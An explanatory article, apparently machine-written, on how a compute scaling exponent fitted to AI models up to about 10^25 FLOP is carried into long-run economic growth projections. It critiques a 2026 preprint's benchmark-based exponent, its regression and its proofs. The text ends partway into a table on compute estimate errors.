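# Extrapolating a compute scaling exponent fitted up to 10^25 FLOP into long-run growth projections

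## What a compute scaling exponent is and how it enters a growth projection

AI models get better as developers use more computation to train them. Researchers who plot performance against computation often find a regular relationship, which they summarize with the compute scaling exponent, the percentage change in performance that goes with a 1% change in computation. Economists are interested in this exponent because AI systems now do some research, and research is a main source of long-run economic growth. If economists know how much AI improves at research with additional computation, they can use a forecast of computation to project growth.

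Any such exponent is estimated from existing models, but the forecasts that use it run for decades and sometimes centuries. For example, *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a preprint from early 2026, uses an exponent of 0.08 taken from models trained with up to about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and some of its growth figures are for 300 years ahead.

### Compute, power laws and the exponent

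A FLOP is a floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute, written C, is the number of FLOP used to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes during training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

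Published figures usually cover the final training run alone. The distinction can matter, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* shows: OpenAI's GPT-5 needed less compute for its final run than the older GPT-4.5, but probably more in total once the experiments beforehand count too. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of training compute.)

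A power law is a relationship in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. For performance P and compute C:

P = k × C^β

Here k is a constant that sets the units, and β is the compute scaling exponent. With β = 0.08, multiplying compute by ten multiplies performance by 10^0.08, which is 1.20. The next factor of ten multiplies it by 1.20 again. Starting from an arbitrary performance of 100 at 10^22 FLOP, the law gives:

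| Compute (FLOP) | Logarithm of compute | Performance | Logarithm of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 22 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 10^23 | 23 | 120 | 2.08 |
| 10^24 | 24 | 145 | 2.16 |
| 10^25 | 25 | 174 | 2.24 |

The two logarithm columns rise in equal steps, one unit for compute and 0.08 for performance, so plotting them against each other gives a straight line with slope β. Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives the equation of that line, log P = log k + β log C. Researchers therefore draw these relationships on log-log axes, where each gridline is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, above the last. Extrapolation looks easy on these axes because it only requires extending the line.

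Returns diminish under a power law because each order of magnitude brings the same percentage gain in performance but takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Doubling performance at β = 0.08 takes 2^(1/0.08), or about 5,800, times the compute. The Automation Thresholds preprint incorrectly states in one place that each further order of magnitude brings a smaller improvement. Under its own formula, the percentage improvement stays the same.

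A small difference in β matters more the more compute grows. Over one order of magnitude of compute, an exponent of 0.06 improves performance by 15% and an exponent of 0.10 improves it by 26%. Over ten orders of magnitude, the first multiplies performance by 4 and the second by 10. Both calculations assume that β stays constant, which researchers can check only within the fitted range, the span of compute that the data cover.

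### The ideas equation

To get from performance to economic growth, a forecaster needs a model of how research produces growth. Economists usually track total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. In the models that matter here, TFP rises because people find new ideas, and the ideas equation describes how fast they find them:

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, and Ȧ is the flow of new ones. R is research effort, which without AI means the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The flow of new ideas depends on research effort and on how much society already knows.

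The power λ measures the return to more research effort. When λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many new ideas, for instance because some duplicate each other's work. The power φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if discoveries get harder to make because earlier researchers already made the easy ones.

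What matters for growth is the flow of new ideas relative to the stock. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same. The flow of new ideas then doubles, but the stock is four times as large, so the growth rate falls by half. Whenever φ is below one, a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth needs an effort that keeps rising. Writing g for a growth rate, the steady state is:

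g_A = λ × g_R / (1 − φ)

Economists call such a model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, and ultimately on population growth, which is set outside the model. With λ and φ both at 0.5 and the number of researchers growing by 1% a year, ideas also grow by 1% a year. These values are close to those in the Automation Thresholds preprint, and the result is close to recent TFP growth.

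The argument that φ is below one is based on history. If φ were exactly one, every increase in the number of researchers would permanently raise the growth rate. Research effort has increased roughly tenfold since 1950, but growth has not sped up. The economist Charles Jones made this argument in 1995, and the preprint uses it.

### AI as extra research effort

AI enters the equation through R. The proofs appendix of the Automation Thresholds preprint writes research effort as the sum of human and machine effort:

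R = L_A + η × M

L_A is the number of human researchers. M is AI capital, the stock of AI systems at work, and η (eta) is research efficiency: how much research one unit of AI capital does, compared with a human researcher. The compute scaling exponent comes in at this point, because efficiency follows a power law in compute:

η = η̄ × C^β

The constant η̄ is a baseline efficiency. The preprint's calibration also multiplies η by a damping factor, which keeps AI below full efficiency until the stock of AI capital reaches a critical size.

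The AI research share ψ (psi) is the fraction of effective research effort that AI supplies, equal to ηM divided by R. Efficiency grows at a rate of β × g_C, where g_C is the growth rate of compute. A growth projection therefore requires both the exponent and an assumed compute path, the amount of compute in each future year. If compute grows fivefold every year, an exponent of 0.08 raises research efficiency by about 14% a year. If compute grows by 3% a year, the same exponent raises it by about 0.25% a year.

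In this model, AI can make growth depend less on population, because companies can build AI capital faster than families can raise researchers, and rising compute makes each unit of that capital more productive. The amount of growth depends on λ, φ and the AI share as well as on β.

The construction relies on assumptions that the data used to fit β do not test. Adding human and AI inputs in R assumes that they are interchangeable, so enough AI capital could replace any number of researchers. A model in which AI needs human researchers for some steps would behave differently.

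The meanings of β and the compute variable C also change when they enter the equation. The Automation Thresholds preprint estimates β from models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and then uses it as the exponent for research efficiency. A 20% higher score on mathematics and coding problems is therefore treated as 20% more research from each unit of AI capital. C is the training compute of a single model in the estimate, but in the growth model it is an index of the compute that the whole economy has accumulated, starting from an arbitrary value of 0.1.

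### What 10^25 FLOP means as a boundary

The largest training runs in 2023 used roughly 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, used 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and by mid-2025 it listed 33 models at or above 10^25. The EU AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks.

The largest training runs have since grown. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's summary page of its main findings lists the later Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

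A newer figure is available only second-hand. Parekh (2026), in the October newsletter post *AI*, relays New York Times numbers that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for another 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. That guess deserves little weight by itself, but it is of the same order of magnitude.

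| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.03 | Epoch AI |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 | Developer's announcement, listed by Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6 | Epoch AI, low precision |
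| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 50 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | nearly 100 | New York Times, relayed by Parekh |

Many of these numbers are rough because developers often publish too little for a direct calculation. In some of those cases, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about a third of an order of magnitude. An error of that size makes a single model's position uncertain but does not change the conclusion that the frontier is now well above 10^25 FLOP.

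Grok 4 is 1.7 orders of magnitude above the 10^25 FLOP boundary, and GPT-6 Astra is about two above it. With β = 0.08, two orders of magnitude should improve performance by about 45%. Some of the models that could test the extrapolation therefore already exist. Any fitted range also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the frontier moves up one order of magnitude every 17 months.

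The upper end of the data in the Automation Thresholds preprint is uncertain. The text puts it at "approximately" 10^25 FLOP, but the summary table includes a model at 2.85 × 10^26 and gives an average of 2.45 × 10^25, which would hardly be possible if the data stopped near 10^25. The text also puts GPT-4 at about 10^24, about one-twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate. If the table is right, the fitted range ends more than an order of magnitude higher than the text states, though Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra would still lie outside it.

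### The Automation Thresholds preprint

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* is a preprint on Research Square. There is no sign of a peer-reviewed version, and the paper's calibration and proofs appendices name no author. In the baseline projection, total factor productivity grows by 4.2% a year in 2050, compared with about 1% before AI, and AI capital reaches its critical size after about 46 years.

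The calibration appendix states that long projections apply β far above the compute levels in the data, where physical constraints, saturating algorithms, data shortages or energy limits could weaken scaling. To address this risk, it uses scenarios with β between 0.06 and 0.10. These allow for a wrong slope, but each keeps β constant throughout the projection, so none covers the possibility that scaling weakens at some level of compute.

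There are other reasons to treat the preprint with caution. The baseline exponent in the calibration appendix is 0.064 in one passage and 0.08 in others. The proofs have more serious problems. In the middle of an argument about wages, the proofs appendix contains the line "Wait, this suggests the premium falls, which contradicts Part 3!" and then the argument starts again. Another proof is meant to show that the AI research share above which growth becomes explosive is higher when humans and AI are imperfect substitutes. Its last step assumes that raising a number to a power greater than one makes it larger, but a feasible share must be between zero and one, and raising such a number to that power makes it smaller.

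So the preprint is poor evidence about future growth. It is still a useful example because it includes each of the steps from benchmark scores to growth rates that readers would otherwise have to guess, and because the ideas equation and the compute estimates do not depend on the preprint.

To do better, a forecaster first has to decide which measure of performance the exponent should describe and establish how precisely the data determine it. They then have to choose a growth model that turns the exponent into a growth rate and a compute path that drives it. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can test whether the exponent holds beyond the fitted range, and shortages of data or slower progress in algorithms may justify a lower one. The range around the final projection has to reflect the uncertainty from all of these choices.

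## Choosing the performance measure that the exponent describes

An exponent describes how one measure responds to compute, and another measure of the same models will usually have a different exponent. For example, *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* reports, across its full sample of 131 models, an exponent of 0.064 for a model's average benchmark score and 0.095 for its best score. For the worst score, the estimate is negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

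Forecasters can choose from at least five kinds of measure. Loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. A benchmark score is the share of test questions a model gets right, and a capability index combines many such scores into one number. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks a model completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. Worker productivity is how fast or how well people work with the model's help.

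| Measure | Unit | Bounded? | Usual form | What a forecaster must assume to get research efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Nats per token (a unit based on natural logarithms) | Yes, by a floor above zero | Power law plus a constant | How much research ability a given fall in prediction error brings |
| Benchmark score | Share of correct answers | Yes, between 0 and 1 | S-shaped curve against log compute | Test questions resemble research tasks, and research output is proportional to the score |
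| Capability index | Points on a scale that a statistical model sets | No | Straight line against log compute | How much research a point is worth |
| Task length | Minutes or hours of skilled human time | No | Power law | How research output grows as AI finishes longer tasks |
| Worker productivity | Time, quality or earnings per task | Quality grades yes, output per hour no | Power law, from few models | Researchers gain as much as the workers tested, and AI working alone gains as much as AI assisting people |

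The evidence for the last two forms is limited. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found a roughly constant exponent for task length over about four orders of magnitude, but in only two model families and with some levelling off at the top of that range. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) estimated that ten times the training compute cuts the time professionals need for a task by about 6%. This implies an exponent of about 0.03 for speed, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

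### Benchmark scores have a ceiling

The Automation Thresholds preprint measures performance as an average score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every answer is correct. A power law with a positive exponent has no upper limit, so it must eventually predict a score above 1. To find out when, start from a score P₀ at compute C₀ and set the predicted score to 1:

P₀ × (C / C₀)^β = 1, so C / C₀ = (1 / P₀)^(1/β)

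In the preprint's subsample of 56 frontier models from 2024 and 2025, the average score P₀ is 0.667 and the exponent β is 0.159. At that exponent, the average model would answer everything correctly with (1/P₀)^(1/β) = 1.499^6.29, or about 13, times more compute. In the full sample, the average score is 0.519 and the exponent is 0.064, so the average model would need 1.927^15.6, or about 28,000, times more compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 13-fold in about a year and a half and 28,000-fold in a little over six years.

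Frontier models may already have passed the compute level above which the fitted line predicts scores of more than 100%. That level is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times the frontier subsample's average of 4.82 × 10^25, and the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra is higher. The estimate is only approximate because a line fitted to logarithms does not pass exactly through the ordinary averages.

The preprint seems to overlook the problem. Its "most critical finding" is that doubling performance takes 78 times more compute on the frontier estimate and about 50,000 times more on the full-sample estimate. But doubling scores of 0.667 and 0.519 gives 1.33 and 1.04, which no model can reach with any amount of compute.

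The ceiling is less obvious in the preprint's growth simulation because the compute index rises only about 500-fold in 200 years. With the baseline exponent of 0.08, that increase would raise a score from 0.519 to 0.85. At its recent pace, actual training compute grows 500-fold in less than four years, so a forecast that combines the preprint's exponent with a realistic near-term compute path would soon reach the ceiling.

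The highest achievable average is often below 1, because benchmarks contain ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. If it were 0.9, the frontier models would reach it with about 7 times more compute instead of 13.

Other curves respect the ceiling. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. They rejected a plain power law for accuracy because its curve can only flatten as compute grows, whereas scores on some benchmarks first rose faster and then slower. They fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy instead:

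−log Q = A / C^c

Q is accuracy, and A and c are constants for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 1 without passing it. The curve's predictions for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit were off by about two percentage points on average.

Differentiating the formula gives the score's local exponent, the percentage change in accuracy for a 1% change in compute at a given point, as c × (−log Q). This falls from 0.69c when a model gets half the questions right to 0.11c at 90% and 0.01c at 99%. So the exponent of a score depends heavily on how hard the test was for the models in the sample.

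Measured improvement also depends on where the scale starts. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. A model that improves from 30% to 40% has raised its raw score by a third. Krajewski and colleagues subtract the part due to guessing and rescale the rest, and by that measure the model's score has tripled.

### Loss has a floor

Loss looks like a safer choice, since researchers can measure it precisely and have studied its relationship with compute for years. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, to check their conclusions, and the formula usually goes by its name:

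L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is loss. E is the loss floor, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by limited model size (N parameters), and the third is the loss added by limited training data (D tokens). The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

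To express loss as a function of compute alone, assume that developers always split their compute between size and data in the best way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. Since C = 6 × N × D, choosing N also fixes D, and loss is lowest where

a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

At 10^25 FLOP, for example, the best choice is a model with about 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. Along this best path, both penalties shrink at the same rate as compute grows, with the exponent

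p = a × b / (a + b) = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.1535

Adding the two penalties gives the reducible loss, R:

R = 1,071 × C^(−0.1535)

R has a constant exponent, but total loss L is E + R, and E does not change with compute. A 1% increase in compute lowers R by 0.1535%, so it lowers L by only 0.1535% × R / L. This percentage fall is the local exponent, which is positive here because lower loss is better. At 10^20 FLOP, R is 0.91 and L is 2.60, so the local exponent is 0.1535 × 0.91 / 2.60 = 0.054. The table repeats the calculation for higher levels of compute. Its last column uses the corrected constants discussed below.

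| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Local exponent | Local exponent, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.91 | 2.60 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| 10^25 | 0.16 | 1.85 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 10^27 | 0.077 | 1.77 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 10^30 | 0.027 | 1.72 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The exponent falls by three quarters between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, then by more than 80% of its remaining value between 10^25 and 10^30. This decline comes entirely from the floor, since the formula assumes that developers never run short of text, chips or electricity. A forecaster who measured the exponent at 10^20 FLOP and kept it constant would predict that loss reaches the floor at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute of GPT-3, and then falls below it.

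One option is to subtract the floor and project the reducible loss, which has a constant exponent in this formula. But nobody observes the floor directly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the 2022 constants did not fit them well, partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit puts the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference of 0.13 is nearly as large as the entire reducible loss that the original formula predicts at 10^25 FLOP.

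The figures for 10^25 FLOP and above are also extrapolations, since the experiments behind the formula used models of up to about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models widens. The table is best used to see how a floor affects an exponent, because the actual loss of a model trained with 10^30 FLOP could be quite different from the table's figure.

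AI could keep becoming more useful even if the exponent for loss shrinks. Loss gives every token equal weight, and most tokens are easy to predict. The few that determine whether a proof is correct or a program runs make up a small part of the average, so a tiny fall in loss could accompany a large gain in research ability. But a forecaster cannot estimate the size of that gain from the loss data.

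### A capability index has no natural exponent

A capability index avoids the ceiling by combining easy and hard tests. When the best models approach full marks on one benchmark, harder ones still separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method and applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

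score = σ(s × (q − d))

where q is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is a slope for that benchmark. The function σ produces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should get half the marks.

Capability q and difficulty d affect the predicted score only through the gap between them. The predictions would stay the same if the researchers added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if they doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

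These choices don't affect the ranking of models, but they determine every percentage difference between them. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, but 35% or 46% higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similarly, a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only a convention.

An exponent is a ratio of percentage changes, so it inherits the problem. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

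q = k × ln C + constant

Estimates of k from three generations of Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20 and average 0.168. The local exponent is k divided by capability, q, so for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, it is 0.063. On the ECI scale, the same relationship gives an exponent of about 0.03. Neither exponent is more correct. The first happens to be almost identical to the preprint's 0.064, but moving the zero point of the capability scale could make it match any positive exponent.

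An index gives a slope in points. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points. Epoch AI says of the ECI that the absolute value of such a slope has no meaning, but that a change in the slope does indicate that progress has sped up or slowed down. This makes the slope useful for monitoring AI progress, but a growth model needs a quantity with a true zero.

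Task length is such a quantity. Using measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of task length rises by 3.69 for each point on their capability index, which explained 85% of the variation. Multiplying 3.69 by the average k of 0.168 gives a compute exponent for task length of about 0.62, or between 0.44 and 0.74 across the three Llama generations. Unlike the exponent of the index, this one does not depend on the index's zero point or units, because any change of units that shrinks k enlarges the 3.69 in proportion. It is also about ten times the preprint's exponent for average scores, although both rely on Epoch AI's benchmark data. Ten times more compute raises the average score by 16% but makes tasks about four times longer. A growth model would give very different results with these two exponents, so the forecaster has to explain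 why either should describe research.

### From a higher score to more research

The Automation Thresholds preprint gives no argument for treating a 5% higher score as 5% more research. It helps to write the assumption down. Suppose that research efficiency η is proportional to the score P raised to some power κ (kappa). Then:

exponent for research efficiency = κ × exponent for the score

The preprint sets κ to one. There is no obvious reason for that value, and simple examples give very different ones.

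If a research project has 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result, raising a model's success rate at each step by 5%, from 0.80 to 0.84, raises its chance of completing the project from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The model then finishes 2.7 times as many projects, and κ is 20. In a different project, AI might speed up only the 30% that consists of coding and calculation, while people spend as long as before on experiments and discussions. If AI does its part 5% faster, the whole project goes only 1.4% faster, and κ is about 0.3. Real research has features of both examples.

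The effect of a 5% gain in accuracy also depends on the starting point. A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 cuts a model's error rate by a fifth, while a rise from 0.95 to 0.9975 cuts it by 95%. A research team that must check every answer would hardly notice the first change, but the second might allow it to stop checking most of them.

Using scores has some merit, because mathematics and programming are a real part of research and the preprint's benchmarks test both. Models with higher scores also tend to be better at other work. Ho and colleagues report that their index predicts task length and ranks models much as users do. In Merali's experiment, models trained with more compute produced better business reports and analyses when working alone. Expert graders rated this work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in training compute.

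This evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Individual benchmarks predict task length less well than the index does. Ho and colleagues' predictions using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that the preprint includes in its average, were worse than guessing the mean. They also warn that benchmarks are often unrealistic, cover only a small part of economically useful work and lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers can train models to do well on popular tests, which raises scores without a matching gain elsewhere.

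Scores also leave out speed and price. A model that answers 5% more questions correctly but costs twice as much to run may do less research per unit of AI capital, which is the quantity required for the growth model.

Merali's results for people working with AI are a further reason for doubt. Stronger models did better work alone, but people produced work of about the same quality whichever model they used. The participants were consultants, data analysts and managers, so researchers might make better use of a strong model. But as long as people direct AI research and check its results, some of the improvement in the models could fail to improve the research.

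The most direct solution would be to measure research output itself by giving AI systems trained with different amounts of compute the same open-ended research problems and the same budget, then counting the usable results. Until someone does that over a wide range of compute, task length is probably a better starting point than an average score, because it has a true zero and no built-in ceiling. It still needs its own κ, because an AI system that can finish tasks four times as long does not necessarily do four times as much research.

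Whichever measure they choose, forecasters should state κ separately and vary it. If the exponent for scores were known to be exactly 0.08, the preprint's range of 0.06 to 0.10 would cover only values of κ between 0.75 and 1.25. A κ of 0.3 would put the exponent for research efficiency at 0.024, and a κ of 3 would put it at 0.24.

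## Estimating the exponent and its uncertainty

Forecasters who have chosen a performance measure can estimate its exponent from published results or from experiments. Published results are easy to collect and include the largest models, but those models differ in much more than compute. In an experiment, researchers train a series of models and change only the compute, which gives a cleaner estimate, but few experiments go beyond small models. The exponent in *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* comes from published results.

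### The preprint's regression

The preprint takes compute estimates and benchmark scores from Epoch AI's database and fits this equation by least squares:

ln P = constant + β × ln C + controls + error

Each model supplies one data point, and the error term is what the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The controls are supposed to account for architecture, specialism and year of release. But the calibration appendix adds architecture and year effects as separate checks, so the main estimates probably use compute alone.

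The full sample contains 131 models from 2020 to 2025. The frontier sample is the subset of 56 models from 2024 and 2025 with at least two benchmark results and at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

| Sample | Score used | β | Standard error | 95% interval | R-squared | Compute multiple that doubles performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Average | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.105 | 0.047 | 50,535 |
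| Full | Best | 0.095 | 0.017 | 0.062 to 0.128 | 0.117 | about 1,500 |
| Frontier | Average | 0.159 | 0.030 | 0.100 to 0.218 | 0.144 | 78 |
| Frontier | Best | 0.182 | 0.024 | 0.135 to 0.229 | 0.233 | about 45 |

The standard error measures how much β would vary between random samples of the same size. R-squared is the share of the variation in log scores that the line accounts for. The last column helps compare exponents, though most of these scores could not double without passing 100%.

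Even the full-sample estimate for average scores is very imprecise. Doubling performance takes about 740 times more compute at the top of the exponent's interval and about 12 trillion times more at the bottom. The R-squared is 0.047, so the fitted line leaves over 95% of the variation in log scores unexplained. The preprint is right that a slope can be informative even when R-squared is low, but any other influence on scores that rises or falls with compute will distort the slope.

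The frontier exponent is 2.5 times the full-sample exponent, and their intervals barely overlap. The preprint suggests that developers now get more out of additional compute. But the two samples also differ in model age and the number of tests run on each model, so the difference between the exponents could have other causes.

### The value and range used in the growth model

The appendix first uses 0.064 as a "conservative" baseline, then switches to 0.08 and calls that an estimate. None of the regressions in the appendix, including more than a dozen robustness checks, gives 0.08. That value is close to the midpoint of 0.064 and 0.095, but the appendix does not explain the choice. The preprint simulates a 500-fold rise in compute over the next 200 years, which raises research efficiency by 49% with an exponent of 0.064 and by 64% with an exponent of 0.08.

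The scenario range of 0.06 to 0.10 does not match the regression either. The top of the range is near the upper end of the full-sample interval, but the bottom is far above the interval's lower end of 0.023. Both frontier estimates are outside the range.

The preprint is just as unclear about the range of compute its exponent describes. The stated limit is about 10^25 FLOP, but the largest model in the summary table used 2.85 × 10^26. The smallest frontier model in that table used 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, yet in one robustness check, raising the minimum for the frontier sample from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP lowers β from 0.159 to 0.147. If the table were right, the higher minimum would exclude no models and β could not change.

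### Better algorithms arrive with more compute

Between 2020 and 2025, developers improved their algorithms and training data while they also increased compute. A regression that leaves out algorithms credits compute with their contribution. To see by how much, suppose that a better algorithm works like a multiplication of compute, and write q for the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln P = constant + β × (ln C + q)

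A regression on ln C alone then gives, on average,

estimated β = true β × (1 + m)

where m is the average rise in q when ln C rises by one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides figures for a rough estimate of m. The paper estimates that developers in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as developers in late 2024 to reach the same score. Over about the same period, the compute of the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold in the paper's data. If algorithms and compute advanced together at these rates, m would be ln 7.5 / ln 5,000, or 0.24, and an estimated exponent of 0.064 would correspond to a true exponent of 0.052. With Epoch AI's much lower compute figure for GPT-4.5, the best-scoring model at the end of the period, compute rose only about 80-fold, which makes m 0.46 and the true exponent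 0.044.

The usual remedy is to add year effects, which give each year its own constant and so remove any progress that all developers share. In the preprint's full sample, year effects reduce β from 0.064 to 0.058 and are statistically insignificant. The preprint concludes that improvements come through compute, but its data may be too noisy to detect algorithmic progress, since Mertens and colleagues find clear period effects with a larger sample and a single test. The preprint also states that it cannot estimate year effects for the frontier sample because all the models date from 2024 and 2025, but two years are enough to estimate one year effect.

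Year effects cannot remove differences between developers in the same year. Developers decide how much to spend on training after they learn from small experiments how good their algorithms are, as Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Companies with the best engineers may also have the most data and compute, which would make m positive. But a company with better algorithms may be able to beat its competitors with a smaller model, which would make m negative.

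Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that m is negative. In training experiments, the exponent for the effect of dataset size on loss is about 0.37. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses published models and allows for progress over time, estimates it at only about 0.04. If selection alone explained the gap, m would be about −0.9. Whitfill treats the comparison as only suggestive because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Still, it shows that an exponent from published models could be much too low as well as too high.

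### Which models get tested, and on what

A model enters a benchmark database only if someone chooses to test it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025 preprint), which extrapolates from such a database, lists selection effects among its limitations and mentions that only successful frontier models get extensive testing.

The direction of this bias depends on which models are missing. Suppose three models trained with 10^23 FLOP would score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and three trained with 10^25 FLOP would score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The two averages give an exponent of 0.088. If nobody tests the weakest small model, the average for small models rises and the exponent falls to 0.062. If a developer instead shelves the weakest large model without publishing results, the exponent rises to 0.105.

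Small models can also do well because developers train them on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. Compute databases normally count only the small model's own training, which makes it look unusually efficient and flattens the slope. In the preprint's ranking, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is fifth with an average score of 0.760, just ahead of GPT-4.5 with 0.737. Training a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 10^24 FLOP even with 25 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 60 times higher. Distillation could explain part of this result, as could the model's specialization in programming or an easier set of tests.

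Over-trained models, by contrast, score too low for their compute. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be best for its compute budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens has about the same loss as a well-proportioned model trained with a ninth of the compute. Over-trained models make the fitted slope too steep if they are mostly at the low-compute end of the sample, and too flat if they are mostly at the high end.

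After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 10th percentile of compute efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match those at the 90th percentile.

Another bias arises because the preprint averages whichever scores are available for each model. The number of tests per model ranges from 1 to 13, although the text lists only six benchmarks. A model that gets 90% on competition mathematics and 10% on research mathematics averages 50%, which is lower than the average of a weaker model that gets 60% on competition mathematics and never takes the harder test. If testers give their hardest problems mainly to large models, the estimated exponent is too low.

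The summary table contains a likely example. The highest average in the full sample is 0.945, but the highest among frontier models is 0.865. So the model with the top average must be from before 2024, have used less than 10^23 FLOP, or have been evaluated on only one test. Most plausibly, it was evaluated on a single easy test.

Using the best score does not solve the problem, because a model that takes more tests has more chances of a high result. If larger models take more tests, their best scores rise and their worst scores fall even when they are no more capable. This could explain part of the gap between 0.064 and 0.095, and why the preprint's estimate for the worst score in the full sample is slightly negative.

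### Errors in the compute estimates

Random errors in C make the estimated slope too flat, because they spread the points sideways without changing their scores. Epoch AI labels its compute figures "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning that they are accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, respectively. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

The table shows how much such errors could matter if every model in the sample has the same label, errors are independent of true compute and scores, and recorded compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

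| Label | 90% interval | Share of the true slope that remains | True β if the regression gives 0.064 |
|---|---|---|---|
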